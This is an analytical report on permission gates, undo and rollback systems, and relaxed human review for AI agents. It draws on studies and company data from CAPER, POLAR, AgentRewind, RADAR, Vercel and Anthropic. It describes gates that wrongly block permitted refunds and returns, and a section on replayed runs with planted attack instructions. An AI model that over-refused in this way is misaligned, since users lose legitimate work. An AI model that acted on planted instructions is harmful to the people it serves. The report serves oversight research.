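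### Blocks that aren't judgments

The refusals that made Claude Code look safer illustrate a wider measurement problem. If a gate blocks an action whenever its model fails to give a usable answer, a test that counts only prevented actions will score those failures as successes.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built a benchmark that exposes this. Each scenario presents one operation, such as a refund, in four situations: two in which the written evidence permits it and two in which it doesn't. A gate that always blocks, or always allows, is wrong half the time. In one test, a small model had to return its decision in a structured format. None of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. The gate blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the model's answers. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations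 went ahead. When the researchers forced the output into the right format, 71 permitted operations went ahead and still no forbidden ones did.

The same study supports setting explicit limits. Two of the eight gates tested decided all 160 situations correctly, which suggests that a capable model can follow written permissions.

It also shows that adding a second reviewer can block many more permitted requests than forbidden ones. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, the best model wrongly approved one and wrongly denied ten. Requiring a second model to agree prevented the one wrong approval but added 171 wrong denials. The second model is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong approval is at least 171 times as bad as a wrong denial. The ratio would have to be higher still in real work, where forbidden requests are rarer than in this test.

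### Judging what a command does

Even with a stated scope, a gate can misjudge what a command will do. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project and could include the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate called CAPER that runs the command before judging it. CAPER takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there with the network off, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

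The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file that it should have left alone. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The researchers varied the evidence that the model received:

| Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Request, command and conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
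| The same, plus the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects reduced the harm, but the model still blocked just as many harmless commands because the predictions left it uncertain. Observed effects allowed it to distinguish the dangerous tasks from their twins. Anthropic's auto mode left harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 3.9% of the twins. However, the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the judge, so the result reflects its design more than the product Anthropic's customers use. The sandbox added only about half a second to each approved command.

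A model can see a command's effects without knowing whether they fall within the task's stated scope. In the storage cleanup, CAPER's report could list every file the command would delete, but the model would still need to know that the colleague's folder was off limits.

This approach works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox. CAPER can record that a command tried to contact a payment service or a mail server, but it can't show what would have happened there. Once such a command runs for real, restoring a snapshot won't reverse the payment or recall the email.

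## Controlled tests: undoing what an agent has done

When restoring a snapshot can't undo an effect, a team needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. Database researchers worked out how to organize compensating actions long before AI agents existed.

### Sagas

A database usually protects a group of related changes with a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Transactions are impractical for long tasks that involve several companies, because an airline won't lock its seats while an agent looks for a hotel. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. A saga splits the task into steps that take effect immediately and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most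 recent.

Suppose an agent arranges a guest speaker's visit in four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a hotel room | Cancel the reservation | A $30 cancellation fee |
| 2 | Pay $400 for the room | Request a refund | The group is without the money for a few days |
| 3 | Email the itinerary to the speaker | Send a correction | The speaker has read the first email |
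| 4 | Book the speaker's train | None, because the step failed | Nothing |

The train is sold out, so the agent sends a correction, requests the refund and then cancels the room. The order matters because later steps often rely on earlier ones. For example, the hotel might need an open reservation to process the refund.

The saga doesn't restore the original situation. The group has lost $30, and the speaker may already have turned down another invitation. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to AI agents and defines a compensated failure as a return to the original state, but its travel example includes cancellation fees.

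The agent would have avoided the worst of this by booking the train before emailing the speaker, because there would have been no email to correct. An agent should generally leave irreversible steps until the steps most likely to fail have succeeded.

SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, so that it can cancel only the affected bookings, and it stores details that a model might forget, such as confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines. Chang and Geng tested it on four planning problems. In one, a delayed flight disrupted a family dinner, and Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, which the instructions forbade. The problems illustrate how models lose track of constraints, but they test planning, so they provide little evidence of how well an agent can cancel real bookings.

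### The agent's memory and the outside world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two things that a rollback might restore. The first is the agent's context, meaning the instructions, notes and results the model is working from. Software can always restore this by deleting the later text. The second is the state of the outside world, such as files, bank accounts and other people's inboxes. Whether this can be restored depends on what the agent did. If an agent sends an email and the system then rewinds its context to an earlier point, the context will contain no record of the email, but the recipient will still have received it.

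The paper sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world:

- **Idempotent** actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. (The word normally describes an action that has no further effect when repeated, which is also true of deleting a file, so "read-only" would be clearer.)
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the outcome acceptable. An agent can cancel a ticket for a fee or follow an email with a correction.
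- **Irreversible** actions have no acceptable remedy. Examples are a settled financial transfer and the deletion of the only copy of a file.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent, however intelligent, can't remove the consequences of the last two classes once it has acted. This follows directly from the definitions, but in practice it means that a team has to change the tools or the order of the steps to reduce those consequences.

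They apply the classes to tasks in which the user changes the instructions partway through. Their rule is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, return to the point just before it, and continue from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this rule produced results about as good as starting over, while discarding about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

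The rule can still undo too much. If the user changes the hotel, the system also reverses everything the agent did after booking it, including a restaurant reservation that the user still wants. Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule picks the return point that requires the least work, but undoing only the affected steps, as SagaLLM attempts to do, could require even less.

*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to rely on undo instead of approval. It suggests letting the agent act, having the user check the result afterwards and undo mistakes, and limiting the damage that the agent can do. The limits are essential because the user may not notice a mistake and some mistakes cannot be undone.

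Rollback remains uncommon in research on agents that keep information from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents and found that 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 overstates how many can reverse effects on the outside world, which Ding and colleagues consider the rarest form of rollback, because it also includes systems that restore the agent's memory or compensate for half-finished tasks. The survey covers research, so it doesn't indicate how many commercial products have an undo feature.

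### Rating actions before they run

A gate can use reversibility only if somebody has rated the actions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
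| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorization |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the full earlier state, the agent already has permission to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. If the shared storage has a nightly backup that only an administrator can restore, a deletion meets the first condition but fails the second, so it belongs in R3.

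The class can depend on the details of the call. A tool that searches a web page changes nothing unless the call also names a file for the results. A database query that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can trigger a function that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool a cautious default class, lower it only for specific, recognized forms of the call, and classify any unknown call as R4.

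They used this scheme to rate 536 tools, with help from AI. Of these, 333 only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are in R4 and only 31 are in R1, where exact restoration is possible.

The ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. The review matched the original class for 75 of them, and almost all the other ratings were stricter. The sample included all 31 tools originally in R1, but the review put only two tools in that class. Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the chance that somebody else sees a change or is notified of it. The review is weak because Sufi is a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions first. Still, a gate that lets R1 actions through without approval would behave very differently under the two sets of ratings.

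Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find out when a gate based on the classes would have required approval. Some runs contained attacks, which were planted instructions for the agent to do something harmful. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to specific actions.

| Rule | Attack actions that trigger a prompt | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs |
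|---|---|---|
| Ask before any change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Classes, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |
| Classes, plus a guard against leaks | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. Visiting a web page counts, because the request itself can carry data to the site. All 11 of the additional attack actions it caught depend on that choice. The addition is worthwhile because it required only nine more prompts, but the five classes seem to have done little by themselves, since in the middle row they caught the same attacks as the simple rule with four fewer prompts. A prompt also stops an attack only if the user reads it and refuses.

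#### A graded score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score from 0 to 1 instead of classes. Before an agent changes anything, their gate searches a hand-written list for actions that would reverse the change. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation with some loss scores less, and an action with no way back scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step:

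score of the sequence = the lowest score of any step in it

The gate blocks anything below 0.80. Taking the lowest score prevents many easily reversed steps from hiding one irreversible step. But it doesn't account for how losses add up, so ten cancellations that each incur a fee can score the same as one.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. It rose for four of the six models on airline tasks, but on shop tasks the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. With that model, the gate blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges, which customers can legitimately request.

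Even the gains on airline tasks may not come from judging reversibility. For one model, the researchers tried a version of the gate that recognized only exact inverses. The airline list contained no exact inverses, so this version refused almost every change. It still improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The task score also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

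The shop results illustrate the general mistake of treating an action as wrong because it is hard to undo. Reversibility determines how much harm an error does, and so affects the approval threshold, but it doesn't indicate whether the action is an error. A gate built on this mistake will block many of the things that users most need done.

### Going back to a checkpoint

Undo can also help an agent finish its task. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint before each decision the model makes. Each checkpoint contains the agent's context and the files in its workspace, which the system stores in a separate version-control repository.

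When the agent decides that it is stuck, it asks for a list of checkpoints, chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then does the following:

1. It restores the files, which includes removing new ones and bringing back deleted ones.
2. It restores the agent's context from that point and discards everything later.
3. It adds the agent's note, along with notes from any earlier rewinds.

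The system reads the results of steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of running those steps again, so an email the agent sent in one of them doesn't go out twice.

The main test used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After a failed submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first. A run ended if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row.

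| Strategy | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62% | 34% |
| Continue, with a small model blocking unsafe actions | 34% | 36% |
| Start over, with notes on earlier failures | 78% | 43% |
| AgentRewind | 88% | 51% |

Starting over with notes achieved more than half of AgentRewind's gain over continuing. For the smaller model, the remaining difference between starting over and AgentRewind could be due to chance. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind solved 74 of 89 tasks, compared with 70 for continuing and 63 for starting over.

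One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalog a set of files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. After repairing the library, it ran the cataloging program with the wrong setting and overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from that point made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over recovered the originals but lost its repairs, and failed 26 further attempts. An agent using AgentRewind went back to just before the cataloging step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

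The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| What the system restores | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Files and context, with a note | 88% |
| Files only, with a note | 66% |
| Files and context, without a note | 51% |
| Context only, with a note | 44% |
| Nothing (continue from the current state) | 62% |

Restoring the context without the files was much worse than restoring nothing. Zhai and colleagues' distinction would predict this, since the context then reflects an earlier point while the files still contain the agent's later changes. Going back without a note was also worse than continuing, presumably because the agent repeated its mistake. This fits Wang and colleagues' estimate that restoring an earlier state would not have been enough in most of their failed runs.

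#### Deciding when to go back

AgentRewind depends on the agent recognizing that it is stuck, and the benchmark helps by reporting each failed submission. Most real tasks don't provide such reports. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a regular review. A language model examines the run whenever the agent asks, and otherwise every four to eight steps, with shorter intervals when the run appears to be going wrong. If the model decides to go back, the system finds the stretch of the run that probably caused the problem. It then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch from which the agent can avoid the problem, to keep as much good work as possible.

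The system also controls what the agent remembers after a rollback. It keeps facts about the environment, such as which door is locked, along with a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the agent's current situation. An agent that picked up a key before the rollback no longer has it, so a note saying otherwise would mislead the agent.

Yu and colleagues tested this method with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and research questions. The method had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type, and its average was 3 to 7 percentage points above the best alternative for each model. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, an agent without any recovery method solved 68% of tasks. Rollback alone raised this to 69% and notes alone to 70%, while using both raised it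 to 77%.

The full method averaged 42 steps, about one rollback and about ten extra model calls per science task. A version that reviewed the run only when the agent asked needed about six extra calls and solved 73% of the tasks. The versions' scores differed by several points without a clear pattern, so some of that gap may be chance.

Rolling back more often doesn't necessarily improve results. GA-Rollback, an earlier method that Yu and colleagues included for comparison, rolled back about three times per science task. It did worse than an agent with no recovery method in seven of the nine combinations.

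Both studies measure whether the agent finished its task, but not damage to anyone else. Both use environments that a program can restore almost perfectly.

### Undoing changes to live systems

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo in a setting closer to real operations. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services, the networks of computers behind many websites. A repair can easily make such a fault worse, so STRATUS treats each attempt as a transaction of up to 20 commands:

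1. It records the current state and a severity score, which is a weighted total of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
2. One agent carries out the repair, while the others can't change anything.
3. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes.
4. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses them in order, starting with the most recent.

The severity may rise temporarily during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises it from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade raises it from 15 to 30, and STRATUS reverses that upgrade.

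Chen and colleagues prove that no completed attempt leaves the severity above its starting level, assuming that undo always works perfectly. To come close to meeting that assumption, STRATUS blocks actions that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

The test used 13 simulated faults and GPT-4o:

| Method | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
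|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent could first undo the failed repair. Retrying with undo cost over five times as much as a single attempt, but only about 20% more per fault repaired. Without undo, retrying cost almost four times as much per repair as a single attempt.

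Thirteen faults is a small test. STRATUS also repaired half of the 18 faults in a second benchmark, but in eight cases it relied on the simulated faults disappearing when it restarted the affected programs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix lasting faults, such as a wrong setting.

The severity score is the main limitation on using this approach elsewhere. Alerts and unhealthy machines are easy to count, and a bad repair usually raises the total. If an agent deleted a colleague's old measurements, no alert would sound and no machine would fail, so a similar system would not undo the deletion. STRATUS works well because its errors can be detected within seconds. STRATUS also can't restore the minutes of service that customers lose while the severity is at 30.

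### How undo fails

Once other people know about an action, no software can fully reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi point out that readers may remember a public message after its author deletes it. AgentRewind also can't reverse network requests or calls to outside services. A correction will usually fix a wrong train time but not a leaked medical record, so whether an email is compensable or irreversible depends on its content.

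Undoing an agent's edit can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit to a different paragraph on behalf of someone else, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. A more cautious method restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did, so it left both edits in place for a person to sort out. A merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but when both edits affected the same line, it also left the decision to a person.

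Databases and code repositories have the same problem. In one test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed. In another test, a contributor saved a change to a code repository after the agent saved one. The command to undo "the last change" removed the contributor's entry from the history and kept the agent's. A test of undo therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

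Other people may also have relied on the mistake. Suppose an agent converts a column of measurements to the wrong units, and a colleague uses the converted values to calculate averages for a report. Restoring the column doesn't correct the report. SagaLLM's record of dependencies could help with the agent's later steps, but it wouldn't include what a colleague did in another program.

A compensating action can also fail. The hotel might reject the refund, or the cancellation deadline might pass while the agent is still looking for a train. Even undo commands that normally work have exceptions. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a version-control program, restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. They also found that reopening a closed tab in Firefox or Chrome's open-source base restored unsaved text in a simple form but not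 in a richer editor, while Safari restored neither. A saga should therefore make compensations safe to repeat, record which ones have succeeded, and pass the rest to a person.

Restoring an agent can cause it to repeat an action. If an agent returns to a checkpoint saved before it emailed the speaker, it may send the email again unless its note mentions the first one. It could repeat a payment in the same way. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what an agent may retry after a restore. The record has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or the rollback will erase it. Giving each payment a fixed identifier also helps if the payment service rejects duplicates.

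Backups can be incomplete or expire. AgentRewind doesn't save files that it recognizes as containing secrets, so it can't restore a password file that the agent has overwritten. Deleted files on the shared storage can be restored for only 30 days, so if one error in ten takes more than 50 days to surface, at least a tenth of the errors will be permanent.

### Making actions easier to undo

Because the agent can't change the reversibility of its tools by reasoning better, teams have to design for it. The common techniques all postpone the permanent effect or keep a way back:

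| Technique | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes the email and a person sends it | The person may send it without reading it |
| Delay before commitment | The mail system holds the message for an hour | It helps only if someone notices within the hour |
| Soft deletion | The agent moves files to a holding folder | The files still take up space |
| Snapshot | The system saves the folder before the agent changes it | Restoring it can erase later work |
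| Dry run | The tool lists what it would delete without deleting it | Conditions may change before the real run |

The user in the storage cleanup wanted to free up space, but soft deletion into a holding folder on the same disk frees none until the files expire. Moving the files to a cheaper backup disk, as STRATUS does, frees the space immediately and keeps them recoverable, though the backup disk costs money.

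A delay should match how quickly people notice errors. Suppose senders notice 10% of their mistaken emails within a minute, 40% within an hour and 45% within a day. Extending the delay from a minute to an hour lets them stop another 30% of the mistakes. Extending it to a day lets them stop only another 5% and makes the agent too slow for urgent tasks. The delay can also differ by action, so that a routine reply waits for a minute and a large payment waits overnight.

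Dry runs take little effort when a tool supports them. In STRATUS, agents simulate commands where possible, which catches some errors without changing the live system. As with CAPER's reports, someone still has to compare the output with the limits of the task.

A system that uses snapshots needs a rule for when saving fails. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the agent can't act until the system confirms that it has saved the current state. If the system can't confirm this, the action returns to its stricter class and the agent has to ask permission. Without that rule, a full backup disk could make a reversible deletion permanent without anyone knowing.

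A team should also test the undo on its own system, since a documented command may fail in ways the team can discover only by testing. For the shared storage, someone could let the agent delete a folder of test files, have a colleague create a new folder with the same name, and then restore the original. The test succeeds only if both sets of files are there afterwards and an ordinary member of the group could have restored the folder without an administrator.

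## Observation: what happens when checks are relaxed in live systems

Most live data on relaxed checks comes from software companies that no longer require a person to approve every code change. Code is a favorable case for relaxing checks because automated tests expose many errors before release and version control lets a team revert a change (restore the earlier code).

Meta has published the most detailed account, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). It describes RADAR, a system that reviews code changes and merges the ones it approves. Meta built RADAR because code was arriving faster than people could read it. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mainly because of AI agents, and the amount of code in each human-written change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

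### How RADAR decides

A change goes through five stages, and a failure at any of the first four sends it to a human reviewer:

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change and applies the rules for that source. Some code is always excluded, such as open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules.
2. **Risk score.** A model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. According to Meta (2025), this model is a fine-tuned version of its Llama language model.
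3. **Model review.** A language model reads the code. It approves the change only if every part falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. One risk signal, such as a suspected bug, is enough to disqualify the change.
4. **Automated tests.** The change has to pass the usual tests and other fixed checks.
5. **Landing.** RADAR merges the change. If a bot wrote it, there is a delay first, during which a person can still reject it.

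The limit on the risk score is a percentile. At the 20th percentile, only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores can continue. The default limits depend on the source:

| Source of the change | Changes that can continue | Record required |
|---|---|---|
| Program that makes a fixed, predictable edit | All | None, because people approve the program in advance |
| AI runbook on an approved list | Safest 50% | 60 days |
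| Other AI runbooks | Safest 20% | 60 days |
| Person | Safest 5% | None, but the author needs a suitable role and experience |

A runbook is a preset prompt for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. To qualify for automatic merging, it needs 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of merged changes. Each runbook also has a daily cap, which ranges from 10 changes to 2,000 for runbooks with a good record. Meta can pause automatic merging for any use that causes an incident, and it permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused one.

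People face the strictest limit, probably because a runbook does one narrow job many times, so its record predicts its next change better than a person's record would.

### How much a clean record proves

The value of 60 days without an incident depends on how many changes the runbook made. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same calculation that Gao used for error ceilings. If N independent actions produced no failures, the highest failure rate ε still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

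(1 − ε)^N = 0.05

Ten clean actions can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. A runbook capped at 10 changes a day makes at most 600 in 60 days, and even if all of them are clean, they can't rule out a failure rate of 0.5%. A runbook that makes 2,000 changes a day can make 120,000 in the same period, which lowers the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out to about one in 40,000. These figures are optimistic because changes from one runbook resemble each other and aren't fully independent.

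The paper also points out that a record earned under review measures the failure rate with a reviewer present, but the team needs to know the rate without one. At Meta, 59% of the changes from the tool that executes these runbooks landed without human revisions. RADAR's published criteria count rejections but not revisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who corrects the target of every database query before approving it. The agent would then have a 100% approval rate, even though it would get every target wrong without the reviewer. A better criterion is the share of changes that people approve without any important correction.

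Even a short track record can justify relaxing a limit slightly. *Pomona* (2026) reports that a team at Bloomberg reviewed 39 changes from an agent over three months. The team accepted 32 of them, 28 without further edits, and then raised the maximum size of a change to 100 lines. This risked little because a person still had to review every change.

### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

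RADAR takes only changes that already look safe, so these ratios don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. With such a score, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whoever reviews them. RADAR is much more selective, since it usually considers only the safest half or less and then discards anything its model review finds doubtful. It also drops runbooks that have caused incidents. Selection could therefore account for most of the fiftyfold gap.

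The ratios may also make RADAR look better than it is, because they are calculated per change reviewed and RADAR landed only 62% of the changes it reviewed. If all its reverts and incidents came from landed changes, and Meta counted only landed changes in the comparison group, the ratios per landed change would be about one half for reverts and one thirtieth for incidents.

A fairer comparison would be with equally low-risk changes that people reviewed. The paper doesn't make that comparison, but a footnote reports that domain experts examined all the incidents. They apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This evidence is relevant, but it relies on hindsight, and Meta doesn't report how many incidents there were.

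#### Moving the threshold

After Meta relaxed the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and 26.31% passed its verification step. The paper concludes that the relaxation increased automation without making the system less safe.

The published numbers can't support either half of that conclusion. They include no approval or verification rates from before the change, and the revert and incident ratios pool all 535,000 changes from both periods. Suppose RADAR's changes caused five incidents in total, and 100,000 of the changes came after the relaxation. The pooled ratio would be the same whether the incident rate rose from zero to one in 20,000 (if all five incidents came afterwards) or barely changed (if only one did).

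Adams and colleagues acknowledge that new sources, models and rules may have arrived around the same time. It is also unclear which sources the relaxation affected, since none of the default limits is the 25th percentile. Still, the comparison supports the conclusion that Meta could run the looser system at large scale without a failure rate high enough to noticeably worsen the overall figures.

A team that moves a threshold can learn more by separately tracking the changes that newly skip review, which here are those between the 25th and 50th percentiles. Averaging them with the safest quarter hides any deterioration. Their revert and incident rates before the move, when people reviewed them, would be a reasonable baseline.

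### Deciding in advance when to stop

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a smaller experiment at the web-hosting company. A language model labelled each code change as high or low risk. At first the labels had no effect. Engineers could then see and dispute them, and in the last phase low-risk changes could merge without a human reviewer. Before starting, Vercel decided to end the experiment if more than 5.1% of changes had to be reverted (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks of live releases tripled, or if the engineers turned against it.

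Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 that somebody reviewed anyway. That difference could easily be chance. The groups also differ, because reviews were voluntary and authors may have asked for one when they were unsure of their work. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.4% observed in the reviewed group.

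The 5.1% limit was too loose for this purpose. Only about 0.2% of low-risk changes needed reverting, so that rate could have risen twentyfold without reaching the limit. Vercel also compared the unreviewed changes with a 1% limit, which is much more useful. A stop limit should be based on the normal failure rate of the changes whose checks the team is relaxing.

Relaxing the check on some changes may have improved human review of the high-risk ones. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Part of that rise may have come from the reasons the model posted on each change, which showed reviewers where to look. Careful routing didn't prevent every failure. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a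 person had approved.

### Anthropic's live sessions

Anthropic has compared its automatic gate with manual approval in real use of Claude Code. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The other measured the severity of the harm:

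| Score | Meaning | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the user's own workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious harm to a live system | Deleting rows from a live database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to a whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic gate. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

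The biggest problem is that these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so the gate would look worse. If it flagged equal numbers of each, the gate would look much better. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions in either group, so nobody else can tell which case is closer to the truth or calculate a margin of error.

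Users also choose the mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching from auto mode to manual approval, as Anthropic recommends, when a session can change live infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore contain more opportunities for harm scoring 7 or above, even if the people checking them are careful. Selection could also work the other way if users who expect the gate to protect them give the agent riskier jobs.

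The grading adds more uncertainty. Reversibility lowers the score, but the session a model grades may not show whether the deleted rows had a backup. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the results from the two models that looked for irreversible damage differed almost fivefold. Anthropic does not report comparing the model's scores with human scores.

Because the scale combines permanence with the extent of the damage, a small permanent loss can also get a low score. In the storage cleanup, the colleague's raw measurements are irreplaceable if there is no backup, but losing them harms one person and no live system. A grader could reasonably score the loss at 4 or 5, and it would then not be counted in the 6.3% or the 2.4%.

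The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment on paid testers and comes from real work, but it is weak evidence that the gate caused the difference. To test that, Anthropic could randomly assign a mode to users willing to accept either, and count serious harms per session started.

### What other companies report

Several other sources give revert rates for code that AI wrote or approved. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company's automatic reviewer approves 19% of changes without human review. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) followed AI-written code at Google for a year. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five coding agents with people in public code projects.

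| Source | Changes | Revert rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Reviewed by RADAR | One third of the comparison rate | All other changes at Meta |
| Vercel | Low risk, no review | 0 of 671 | 2 of 513 low-risk changes with a review |
| Intercom | Written by AI, backend | 0.53% | 5.39% for human-written backend changes |
| Tran and colleagues | Written by AI, C++ | About 0.9 times the comparison rate | Human-written C++ |
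| Kraishan | Written by five agents | 6.1% to 14.5% | 11.5% for human-written changes |

Only the first two rows concern relaxed review. Intercom's tenfold gap compares AI and human authors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the automatic reviewer. Agents also drive more than 93% of Intercom's changes, and the few that people still write are probably unusual. Downtime from faulty code changes is a more relevant measure. It fell by 35% over nine months while the number of releases doubled, although many other things changed at the company in that time.

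The rate in Kraishan's data varied by agent, which is a reason not to judge "AI code" by a single average. OpenAI's Codex had the lowest rate and Devin, another coding agent, the highest. However, users decide which agent gets which task, so the differences may partly reflect the tasks. The data also ends in July 2025, before the current models.

By contrast, *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani) cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per code change rose by 243% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. This is a second-hand vendor figure, and it measures AI use as a whole rather than relaxed checks specifically. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the companies that publish their successes are typical.

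### Errors nobody noticed

Each of these recorded rates is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people notice, and relaxing a check can change both. Suppose 30 errors per 1,000 changes get through with human review, and people later notice and revert 20 of them. Without review, 40 get through, and people notice and revert 16. The revert rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, while the number of errors still in the code would rise from 10 to 24.

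This could happen because review also teaches people about the code. Someone who has read a change is more likely to recognize its effects when something behaves strangely a month later. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of this shared knowledge acceptable for now, but they expect it may become less acceptable as RADAR covers more changes.

#### Reverts

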